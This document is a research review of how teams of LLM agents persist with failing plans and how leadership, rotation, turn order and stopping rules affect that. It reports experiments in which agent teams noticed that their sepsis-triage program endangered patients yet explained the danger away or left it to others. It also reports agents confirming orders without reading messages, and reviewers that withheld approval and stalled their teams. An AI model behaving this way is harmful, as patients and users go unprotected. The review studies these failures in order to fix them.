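The planted-error experiments usually left a correct version somewhere in the team, such as a sound answer from another debater or an undamaged copy of the evidence. When every member has accepted a failing plan, there may be no correct version left. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing this when they let a fault damage the evidence on every route. Sequential and flat teams each failed in all 18 of their runs, even with protections that had worked against a more limited fault. If all the members' answers are wrong, no rule for choosing among them can help, which is also why voting fails when members share an error.

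In the cascade model too, once every agent holds a false claim, only the correction rate can reduce the number who hold it. With the fitted rates for the mesh, 2.5% of holders would drop the claim each round, but most would soon readopt it from teammates, and about 97% of the team would still hold it in the long run. The star's fitted correction rate is zero, so no agent would ever drop it. Rates for copying a codeword cannot predict how a team treats a real plan, but they show that a structure that limits the spread of new errors may do nothing to correct errors the team already holds.

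A correction also has to spread through the team. Like a worker with a planted error, the shop tester is one worker making an unwelcome claim. A manager who contains workers' errors by checking their claims should let the tester's finding through, but one who contains them by giving little weight to anything workers report will block it too. The results from Xie and colleagues don't distinguish between these two kinds of manager, because the planted notice was always out of date.

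The same danger affects a filter that Xie and colleagues propose as a safeguard. It compares each new claim with those it has already confirmed, sends contradictory claims back for correction, and eventually leaves out any that the sender does not change. If the filter had confirmed, from old measurements, that the search code was causing the delay, it would treat the tester's finding as the error. To test whether a team can question its own plan, experimenters would need to plant both true corrections and false claims after the team has accepted the plan, and count how many of each get through.

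## Changing the leader and rotating roles

When a whole team has accepted a failing plan, one remedy is to bring in a leader who had no part in choosing it. Experiments on people suggest this can help. With LLM agents, the result depends on what changes at the handover, because the new leader may be a copy of the old one reading the same messages.

### Replacing the leader of a human team

The closest human evidence comes from two experiments in *The Effects Of Leadership Change On Team Escalation Of Commitment* (Kalmanovich-Cohen, Pearsall and Christian, 2018). In the first, 132 business students in 44 teams of three ran a simulated food truck and tried to earn as much as possible by finding the best location and menu (Roberto, 2020). After the first phase, half the teams got a new leader from another team, and then all the teams discussed their results. Teams with new leaders changed their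 tactics more in the second phase, according to *New boss?*, an article from the researchers' business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler.

Some of those teams may have dropped tactics that were working, so the second experiment is closer to a test of escalation. It involved 255 students in 50 teams that had worked together all semester, each under a randomly chosen leader. The teams played consultants to a business that was losing revenue and market share. They planned their approach over two sessions and carried it out in a third, during which feedback showed how well each tactic was working. Just before the third session, half the teams got a new leader from another team. These teams were less likely to escalate their commitment to tactics that were doing badly, more likely to replace them with better ones, and scored higher on average.

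Kalmanovich-Cohen and colleagues argue that a new leader prompts the team to reflect on its work, which shifts its attention from further investment to correcting errors. The team has to explain its reasoning to someone who has no earlier decision to defend. In the food truck study, the teams that kept their leaders also held a review meeting, so the meeting alone cannot explain the result. But the new leaders had also seen how another team's tactics turned out, so they may have contributed information as well as a fresh view.

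*An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found that the benefit of replacing a decision maker may depend on how the organisation judges the original decision. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross had advised companies to replace decision makers periodically during a project, or to have different people make the first and later decisions. The study tested this advice on 123 employees of an engineering firm. In its scenario, a manager had authorised $100,000 to win a sale and spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing therefore had an expected value of −$20,000, compared with zero for stopping.

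Half the participants imagined that they had authorised the money, and half that a predecessor had. The scenario described the original decision either as good judgement or as poor judgement that had led to a possible disaster. This is how many chose to continue:

| Who authorised the money | Described as good judgement | Described as poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
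| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the original decision makers continued, compared with 45% of the replacements. Replacements seem to have been less likely to continue than the original decision makers when the company had praised the decision, and more likely to when it had criticised the decision. The first difference is borderline, though, and the second could easily be due to chance. Barton and colleagues advise companies to keep the original managers and be blunt about disappointing results. But criticism may not explain the difference by itself, because the wording of the options also changed. One group could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while the other had to accept a loss of $60,000.

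Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted more write-offs of bad loans and larger provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to lose. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which is evidence against the simplest reverse explanation, that executives lost their jobs for admitting losses. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* points out that turnover among chief executives correlates with the performance of the firm, its industry and the economy, so a common cause could still explain both the turnover and the recognised losses. New executives also have a selfish reason to recognise old losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

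### From one replacement to regular rotation

All of these studies concern a single change of leader, and there is much less evidence on regular rotation. In some teams, such as those that spend the winter in Antarctica, leadership already passes to whoever has the right expertise for the current phase of the mission. But researchers know little about how the timing of these changes affects a team, according to Marques-Quinteiro and colleagues.

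Unlike a replaced leader, who usually leaves the team, a leader whose turn has ended stays and can keep defending the plan. *Not Even the Past* proposes that employees compare a new leader with the previous one, so an inspiring predecessor limits what the successor can achieve. In a team that rotates its leader, members would make this comparison at every handover, while the previous leader was still on the team.

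Rotation also happens on schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the shop example, switching from the rewrite to the database repair is worth 4 units. Suppose a new leader would make that switch in half of the cases where the old one would not. If the team changes leaders only after bad news, when there is an 80% chance that the plan is failing, the change is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6 units. If it changes leaders on a fixed date, when the chance is 20%, the change is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 units. A scheduled handover that loses more than 0.4 units through delay and repeated work does more harm than good, even before counting the sound plans that new leaders abandon.

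### What changes hands between agents

A new human leader is a different person with different memories. In an agent team, a handover can change one or more of the title, the power to decide, the underlying model and the transcript that the leader reads.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing a reviewer's power to block answers can greatly improve a team's recovery from mistakes, even when the role titles stay the same. The teams had a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all running on the same model, and solved competition mathematics problems. If the Reviewer approved an answer, an evaluator with access to the solution returned a verdict and, after a mistake, a hint. Reviewers often withheld approval, which left their teams deliberating without feedback. Teams using the model gemma-4 recovered from 19.8% of wrong first answers. When Yang and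 colleagues kept the titles and instructions but submitted an answer in every cycle regardless of approval, recovery rose to 61.3%.

Much of this gain came from extra verdicts and hints, and few real projects have an evaluator that knows the answer. Still, giving the Reviewer's title to another agent would probably have achieved little if the new Reviewer were just as reluctant to submit. Titles can affect other behavior, though. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent's rate of correcting the same false claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points under different role labels.

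Suppose the shop team's leader hands over to a copy of the same model, with the same transcript and instructions. A language model's response depends on its parameters, its input and some randomness, so the copy is as likely to continue the rewrite as the old leader was. If that chance is 90% at each of five checkpoints, the team continues the rewrite through all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, whether one agent makes every decision or five copies make one each.

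Telling the copy that a predecessor chose the plan changes its input slightly, but in Barkett and colleagues' study, the agent that inherited a failing investment did not divest more than the agent that had made the investment itself. Xiao and Yu also found that agents persisted about equally no matter who had supposedly written the notes. A new human leader may help because they don't feel responsible for the plan, but these agents showed no sign of feeling responsible in the first place. Reflection, the other part of the human explanation, could still apply to agents if the prompt tells the new leader to review the results before continuing, but the programmer could give the old leader the same instruction.

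Changing the transcript or the model could have more effect, at a price:

| New leader | What could change | What the team could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same transcript | Almost nothing beyond the title | Almost nothing |
| Same model, fresh context | The pull of earlier steps | The record of what has failed and why |
| Different model, same transcript | Preferences and blind spots of the old model | Skill, if the new model is weaker |
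| Different model, fresh context | Both of the above | Both of the above |

The evidence that a fresh context helps is indirect. Most models in Xiao and Yu's search task changed course less often when they started with a record of dead ends. A fresh copy of the shop's leader would not have hours of messages about the rewrite to imitate, but it might propose the rewrite again for the same reasons as the first copy, unless it learns about the tester's measurement.

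A summary can pass on such findings without the whole transcript, but whoever writes it has a lot of influence. If the outgoing leader writes it and leaves out the measurement, the new leader won't know that the plan is failing. It may be safer to hand over the test results, a list of failed attempts and an estimate of what the plan still requires, without the old leader's case for the plan. Nobody seems to have tested which kind of summary works best.

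There is better evidence for switching models. Fang, Wei and Chen (2026), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration*, built a system that passes an unfinished answer from one model to another. The system diagnoses what is wrong with the answer, picks the model most likely to fix it and checks whether the change helped. On tests of coding, mathematics, general knowledge and data visualisation, it always beat a single model that reflected on its own work, so switching models improved answers more than another round of revision by the same model.

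But this system chooses a successor to repair the current solution, not to decide whether it is worth repairing. A successor that is better at programming might just finish the useless rewrite sooner. Kim and colleagues also found that different models make many of the same mistakes, so a new model may miss the same problems as the old one.

### Elections and turns

Agents can also choose their own leader. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several leadership arrangements among three GPT-4 agents doing chores, such as preparing afternoon tea, in a simulated home. GPT-4 is now an old model, but few later experiments have compared a changing leader with both a fixed leader and no leader.

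| Arrangement | Steps to finish | Tokens exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 57.8 | 67 |
| Fixed leader | 54.7 | 55 |
| Fixed leader whom the others may correct | 50.7 | 63 |
| New election about every ten steps | 49.2 | 135 |

The teams with elections were the fastest, but they exchanged more than twice as much text as the teams with a fixed leader. Their speed advantage over the fixed-leader teams is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Their advantage over teams whose members could correct the leader is small enough to be due to chance. Letting agents object to a leader's instructions may therefore bring most of the benefit of electing a new one, with much less communication. Agents sometimes voted for a teammate because it had found a useful item, but Guo and colleagues usually could not tell whether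 a vote had a good reason.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, held an election in each of up to six cycles. Eight agents harvested a shared resource that regrew after each harvest, and the simulation ended if they took too much. Candidates had different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive, and each proposed a policy. These are the results for GPT-4o agents with instructions to be honest:

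| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, aims to benefit the group | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 |
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, aims to benefit itself | 165.1 | 3.2 |
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 |

Across all the models, groups with elections harvested 16.7% more and survived 35% longer than groups with fixed leaders. But the fixed leaders included competitive ones that nearly always ruined the resource. Elections kept groups from being stuck with such a leader, though the best fixed leader did better than the elected ones. Regular elections did not amount to rotation, because voters kept favouring candidates who put the group first.

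In the shop, elections would not help the tester if the other four agents support the rewrite, because they can elect one of themselves every time. Under a fixed schedule, the tester's turn comes eventually, on average third out of five if the order is random. If the next leader can undo the tester's decision, the team may stop the rewrite for one turn and then start it again. If stopping is final, rotation gives every member the power to end the plan.

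That power can also end sound plans. Suppose each of five agents independently has a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a sound plan. A majority vote has a less than 1% chance of stopping it, but a full rotation in which any leader can stop it for good has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). If the agents are copies that make the same mistakes, rotation causes fewer false stops, but it is also less likely to bring in a leader who notices that a plan is failing.

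Some existing systems rotate leaders for a different purpose. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes one designed to withstand sabotage. In each round, a different leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the answer gets less than two-thirds of the weighted vote, the next leader proposes one. This rejects unpopular proposals, but a failing plan that most agents support would pass at once. Jo also warns that an answer can pass even when better ones exist, and that several bad leaders in a row cause long delays. In Jo's alternative, which has no leader, some agents write answers in parallel and others score them all.

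*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes *Aegean*, a system in which agents elect a new leader when the old one stops responding. Before continuing, the new leader collects the solutions that enough of the agents already hold. This preserves the team's progress after a technical failure, but it would also pass a failing plan on to the next leader.

Roles can also be assigned by ability. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three models auditioned for each role in a debate before every question. The models scored one another's attempts, and the model with the highest score got the role for the whole debate. On 448 graduate-level science questions, accuracy in one form of debate was 59.2% with this method, 54.2% when the best single model filled every role, and 50.7% to 55.6% with three random assignments. Part of the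 gain may come from the extra work the models did on each question during the auditions. The result suggests that rotating roles without regard to ability hurts performance, since it regularly gives roles to models that are worse at them. But choosing the agent that its peers score highest could keep a lone dissenter out of power, just as an election could.

### The order of speaking

Turn order can give an agent influence even if the rules give it no authority. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested this in debates where all the agents answered at once and then read everyone's answers in a set order. Putting the correct answers at the end of the list raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic problems from 70.4% to 81.8%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.4%, while the stronger qwen-plus did not improve.

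Later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. In one test, the list began with answers from 40 agents that held one view. Adding answers from 20 agents with the opposite view at the end changed the result by 50%, even though those agents were outnumbered two to one. No agent had seen the others' answers before giving its own, so the advantage came from an answer's position in the text rather than the chance to reply.

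A programmer may create this hidden form of authority by accident, for example by always listing the manager's message last. In the shop, the tester's measurement might have more influence at the end of the list than at the beginning, even if every agent has an equal vote. Rotating the order between rounds would spread the advantage, but the agent listed last before the vote would still have it. Giving each agent the messages in a different random order would be fairer, but it would not necessarily make the team more accurate, because random and fixed orders did about equally well in the debates.

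In real tasks, nobody knows in advance which answer is right, so Zhang, Zheng and colleagues suggest putting the answer with the most agreement last. This order improved accuracy in most of their tests, usually by less than 4 points. It could harm a team with a failing plan, because the four supporters of the rewrite already have the majority and would also speak last.

### The missing comparison

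No published experiment appears to compare rotating authority with a fixed leader and a flat group on a failing plan. Guo and colleagues come closest in design, but their agents did housework and had no failing plan to abandon. Agachan and colleagues varied the Manager's power but kept the same agent as Manager throughout. Kwak compared leadership styles but did not pass leadership between agents. Kwak did find that a leader choosing its actions at random corrected wrong majorities no better than a vote, which gives some reason to doubt that changing the leader would help if the change were unrelated to the evidence.

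A direct test would give all three kinds of team the same plan, the same bad news and the same chances to stop. Among the rotating teams, experimenters would vary whether the new leader is a copy of the old one or a different model, and whether it receives the full transcript or only the results. They would also clear a fixed leader's transcript whenever the rotating teams change leaders, to test whether any benefit comes from the new leader or from forgetting. Some of the plans would have to be sound, to identify teams that drop any plan at a handover.

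## Who is responsible for stopping

A team can carry on with a failing plan even if no member favours it. Suppose each of the five shop agents is building one part of the rewrite. Any of them could measure whether the finished parts make searches faster, but each has its own part to finish and assumes that another agent will do the measuring, so nobody finds out that the rewrite is useless. A vote would not help, because no agent has a reason to call one. A new leader would not help either if it also assumed that another agent would do the measuring.

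Adding agents can make a check less likely. Suppose an agent working alone would run the check 90% of the time. If each of five agents runs it only 20% of the time because it expects the others to, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The five-agent team is less likely to check than the lone agent whenever each member's chance of checking is below about 37%.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people are less likely to deal with a problem when others could deal with it too. A team of agents shows the same effect if it fails to handle a problem that any one of its members would have handled alone.

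Diffusion of responsibility might also reduce escalation in human groups, a possibility relevant to Whyte's 1991 paper *Diffusion of responsibility: Effects on the escalation tendency*. If people persist because they need to justify an earlier choice, those who share the blame have less to justify and should find it easier to stop. But shared responsibility may also lead a group to take more risks. Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, found that people took greater risks with real payoffs after discussing a decision and reaching consensus. Continuing a failing plan is often the riskier choice, so this effect would favour persistence.

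Sharing responsibility may harm teams of LLM agents without helping them. Shared blame should change little for agents that act much the same whoever made the earlier choice, as in Barkett and colleagues' study. But each agent can still skip a check because it expects another to do it.

### Eight coders and no check

*Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, measured how often this happens. Agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

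No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient, while an average of $1,000 pays for treating only 14. The agents therefore had to decide how much of each goal to give up.

In some runs, one agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders shared their files but could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

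The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview (the most capable model tested), 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A more capable model does not always have a larger gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 for the others.

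To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of the average gap remained between single agents and teams that had behaved alike in these respects:

| Behaviour taken into account | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|
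| None | 24.1 |
| Testing | 18.4 |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 |

The three behaviours together accounted for 84% of the gap. More than half of the gap disappeared only at the last step, which suggests that teams often saw the danger but did not act on it. Some agents explained the problem away or treated it as another agent's business. That can be reasonable for an agent whose instructions cover one part of the program, but it leaves nobody to deal with a fault in the program as a whole.

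The estimate has weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's final score, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. Runs that tested more may also have differed in other ways. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

This experiment also did not test escalation. A program that caught fewer cases usually cost less, so some teams may have weighed the goals differently without neglecting anything. But a team with a failing plan has to take the same steps of testing it, noticing the failure and acting on it, and a division of labour can interrupt any of them.

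### Naming one agent

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the teams. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the changed teams' programs caught than the original teams' programs, and how much of each gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change to the team | Gain (points) | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
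| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The project manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any coder's files. This worked for most models but less consistently for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The sepsis teams reliably matched a single agent only when they had both a lead and a specification.

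The group chat's average gain could be due to chance, although the chat partly helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. One likely problem is that when a warning goes to nine agents, it is unclear which of them should act on it.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow coders or the project manager. A reviewer considers one part at a time, while the danger may come from how the parts work together. Instructions to consider the safety of the whole program did not solve this. A reviewer who notices a fault in another agent's part still cannot fix it and can only send the part back to its author.

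Two other ways of assigning responsibility also failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. In one, every coder was told it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the other, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who would decide what to do. The successful arrangement gave one agent both the duty to check and the power to make repairs.

This matters for comparing flat and leader-led teams because the original teams already had a leader. The project manager could divide and assign the work, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the result was safe. A shop team whose leader only hands out parts of the rewrite could miss the database problem as easily as a flat group. A flat group could avoid this by making the tester responsible for search speed and letting it halt the rewrite, while still voting on every other decision.

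Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification worked differently, by making each coder more cautious within its own part. It did not lead the teams to test more or notice more harm. A specification could also state in advance what result would end the plan, such as no improvement in waiting times after the first finished part. This result doesn't show whether agents would obey such a condition, because the specification described a safe program and not a reason to stop.

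A lead also helped teams writing consulting proposals, some in response to unethical requests, such as for help evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did. All the models in these experiments came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### A leader for a shared budget

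Responsibility can also lapse when agents share money or computing time and someone must decide which work to drop. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave an agent to each of 4 to 16 researchers, whose jobs shared one overnight budget that was too small for all of them. In one case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that models process) and the budget was 100 million. Starting every job would leave many unfinished, so the agents had to cancel or postpone the less valuable ones.

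With Claude Opus 5, teams of equals achieved 30% of the best possible value, while one agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Agents in larger teams also left more to others. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. At every team size, teams with a leader achieved between 13 and 57 percentage points more of the best possible value. The leader helped even when the other agents could still change their own jobs and had only been told to follow its decisions. In groups of four and eight, teams with leaders told to rank jobs strictly by value did better than the single agent. These leaders were also told that giving a job nothing was a normal outcome, which may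 have made it easier for them to stop work that another agent wanted.

A leader without such guidance could make things worse. In another test, four agents each had a software change to finish before a release, but the shared test machine had time for only three. The table shows the share of the best possible value that the agents achieved in the hardest version of this test.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
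|---|---|---|
| Equals | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Equals who know the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Equals who know the order and must drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Leader, order of priority and last change dropped | 95% | 96% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what to drop, and agents that knew this could do without a leader. However, the figures for the last three arrangements come from five or fewer runs per model. In addition, a human release manager set the order of priority, and a team in trouble may have nobody to do that.

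In a third test, agents arranging shared meals and trips often confirmed an order before reading a message that should have changed it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5. When only a leader could confirm, 47% succeeded, about the same as in a plain rerun (46%). Unread messages caused the failures, and giving one agent the final say did not make it read more. When the software blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

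The agents in these tests served different users with competing wishes, so their failures may partly reflect conflicting goals. The shop agents all share the goal of a faster search page, but they would still have to settle who decides to drop the rewrite.

### When to stop repairing

A rule in the surrounding program can determine in advance when work should stop, so that no agent has to decide. One such rule applies to a common loop in which one agent checks a plan and another repairs it whenever the check fails. Extra rounds can make the plan worse, because the checker may reject a sound plan and the repairer may then break it.

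Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, compare the good and harm that another repair is likely to do. Let *b* be the probability that the current plan is sound, α the chance that a repair fixes a broken plan, and β the chance that it breaks a sound one. The expected change in the probability that the plan is sound is:

gain = (1 − *b*)α − *b*β

Another repair is worthwhile only if *b*, the team's estimate of the probability that its plan is sound, is below α/(α + β), where α is the share of broken plans that repairs fix and β is the share of sound plans that they break. If α is 30% and β is 60%, the limit is one third. A team that thinks its plan has a 50% chance of being sound should therefore leave it alone, because another repair would lower that chance to 35%.

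The program estimates *b* from eight yes-or-no verdicts by the checker, adjusted for the checker's known error rates. It estimates α and β from up to 300 earlier repairs whose results are known. A cautious alternative needs none of these estimates and replaces a plan only if the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes than the old one.

Wu, Shen and colleagues tested both on school mathematics problems with small, older models. In the "stress" settings, a deliberate mismatch in the prompts made repairs harmful. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

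| Model and setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

Five compulsory repairs helped in the favourable setting but ruined most answers under stress. With Qwen, the stopping rule adapted to both settings, though under stress its advantage over making no repairs could be due to chance. With Llama, the checker could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so the rule misjudged when to stop. Even with a much more accurate checker, five rounds of repair cut the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 9.7%.

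A leader who can always order another revision runs the same risk, and could use this rule to decide when to stop revising. But stopping here means accepting the current plan. If a plan has a 10% chance of being sound and repairs almost never work, a leader following the rule can only keep repairing the plan or accept it as it is, because the rule doesn't include abandoning it.

### Repair, replan or abandon

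Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, adds that option. The theory covers an agent whose plan breaks partway through, for example because a tool stops working. What matters is the depth of the damage, the share of the remaining steps that are broken or depend on a broken step. The three options have these values:

- **Repair:** the value of the best available plan, minus the loss from keeping a patched plan, the cost of the repair and the disruption to others.
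- **Replan:** the value of the best available plan, minus the cost of making it and the disruption to others.
- **Abandon:** whatever else the agent could achieve instead.

Disruption is harmful because other agents may have built on the old plan, and replanning usually changes more of it than repair does. The main condition is that as damage gets deeper, repair takes more effort, changes more of the plan and leaves a worse result, until repairing total damage is no better than replanning, disruption aside. If this holds and disruption is not too harmful, there is a single level of damage below which the agent should repair and above which it should replan. If even a new plan is worth less than abandoning the goal, the agent should repair shallow damage and give up when the damage is deep.

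In Tewari's baseline case, a plan has 30 steps left and the best plan is worth 40. Replanning is worth 31, because making a new plan subtracts 3 and the disruption subtracts 6. Abandoning is worth 20.

| Depth of damage | Repair | Replan | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | **36.7** | 31 | 20 |
| 65% | 31.0 | 31 | 20 |
| 80% | 28.2 | **31** | 20 |

The agent should repair damage up to a depth of about 65% and replan above that. If nobody else relied on the plan, disruption would carry no penalty and this threshold would fall to about 32%. If abandoning were worth 33 instead of 20, replanning would never be the best choice, and the agent should give up once the damage passed about 54%.

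A team may have good reason to keep a plan that a lone agent would drop, because changing the plan disrupts its members' work. Only the disruption that a change would cause matters here, so this is not a sunk-cost argument.

The way a plan divides the work also affects whether to repair or replace it. If 30 steps form one chain, a broken step affects 15.5 steps on average, or 52% of the plan. If they form five separate chains of six, it affects 3.5 steps, or 12%. If disruption carries no penalty, the average break would call for a new plan in the first case and a repair in the second.

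Tewari also considers plans that break repeatedly. If each repair makes the plan less efficient to run, the agent should eventually rebuild it, even if the latest fault is small. A team could apply this by counting repairs since the last new plan, and the count would carry over if the leader changed. Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision to repair or rebuild.

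Numerical checks found no errors in the mathematics, but they did not test whether agents that follow the rule do better. The basic theory also assumes that an undamaged plan is as good as any alternative, and the shop example shows that this can be false. After the tester's finding, the team can still write all the remaining code in the rewrite, so the depth of the damage is zero, but the finished product would be useless. A team would need someone to check separately whether the plan still serves its purpose.

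### Fresh starts on a schedule

Deciding when a plan is stuck can be hard, and a fixed schedule removes the need to decide. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on a research problem often stopped improving at very different scores. Each run mostly refined one family of ideas, which the paper calls an "idea basin".

Their remedy starts with four agents and continues with the best. The program makes four copies of that agent after a third of the budget and again after two thirds. Each copy keeps all the files but starts with an empty conversation and gets about 6% of the budget. The program then continues with the highest-scoring copy. Across 13 tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs and 0.47 for one long run, all with the same total budget.

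Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the conversation raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, making copies without clearing the conversation raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The gain from clearing the conversation is more direct evidence that a fresh context helps than the results from search tasks, because the model and the files stayed the same.

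Scheduled restarts were less disruptive here than a scheduled change of leader might be in the shop, because the copies kept all the finished work. On a code-breaking task, however, one long run scored higher on average than runs with restarts (155.3 compared with 144.6). The method also depends on a score that measures the right thing. If the shop team scored its copies by how much of the rewrite they finished, it would choose the copy most committed to the failing plan.

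### Separating exploration from checking

A team can also build the decision to move on into the order of its work. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, applied ideas from human management to research-level mathematics. Agents that work together on a proof tend to settle on one approach too soon. The phased organisation explores alternatives, then has a team check each promising answer. All the agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and faced the same 23 very hard problems:

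| Organisation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| Team of four | 57% |
| Phased organisation | 78% |

These percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 problems. The last two differ by only five problems, which could be due to chance.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that agents with no set roles solved more puzzles when they shared their discoveries. A team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. But independent agents could do better when computing time was short or progress was hard to measure. A separate checking phase suits mathematics because a checker can examine each step of a proof, whereas a business plan may have nothing as clear to check until late in the work.

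The mathematics result suggests that teams can avoid getting stuck on a poor approach if they keep looking for alternatives and check answers separately. It does not show that a leader is better than a group of equals, because exploration, checking and the division of work all changed at the same time. A flat group could follow the same phases if the surrounding program enforced them.
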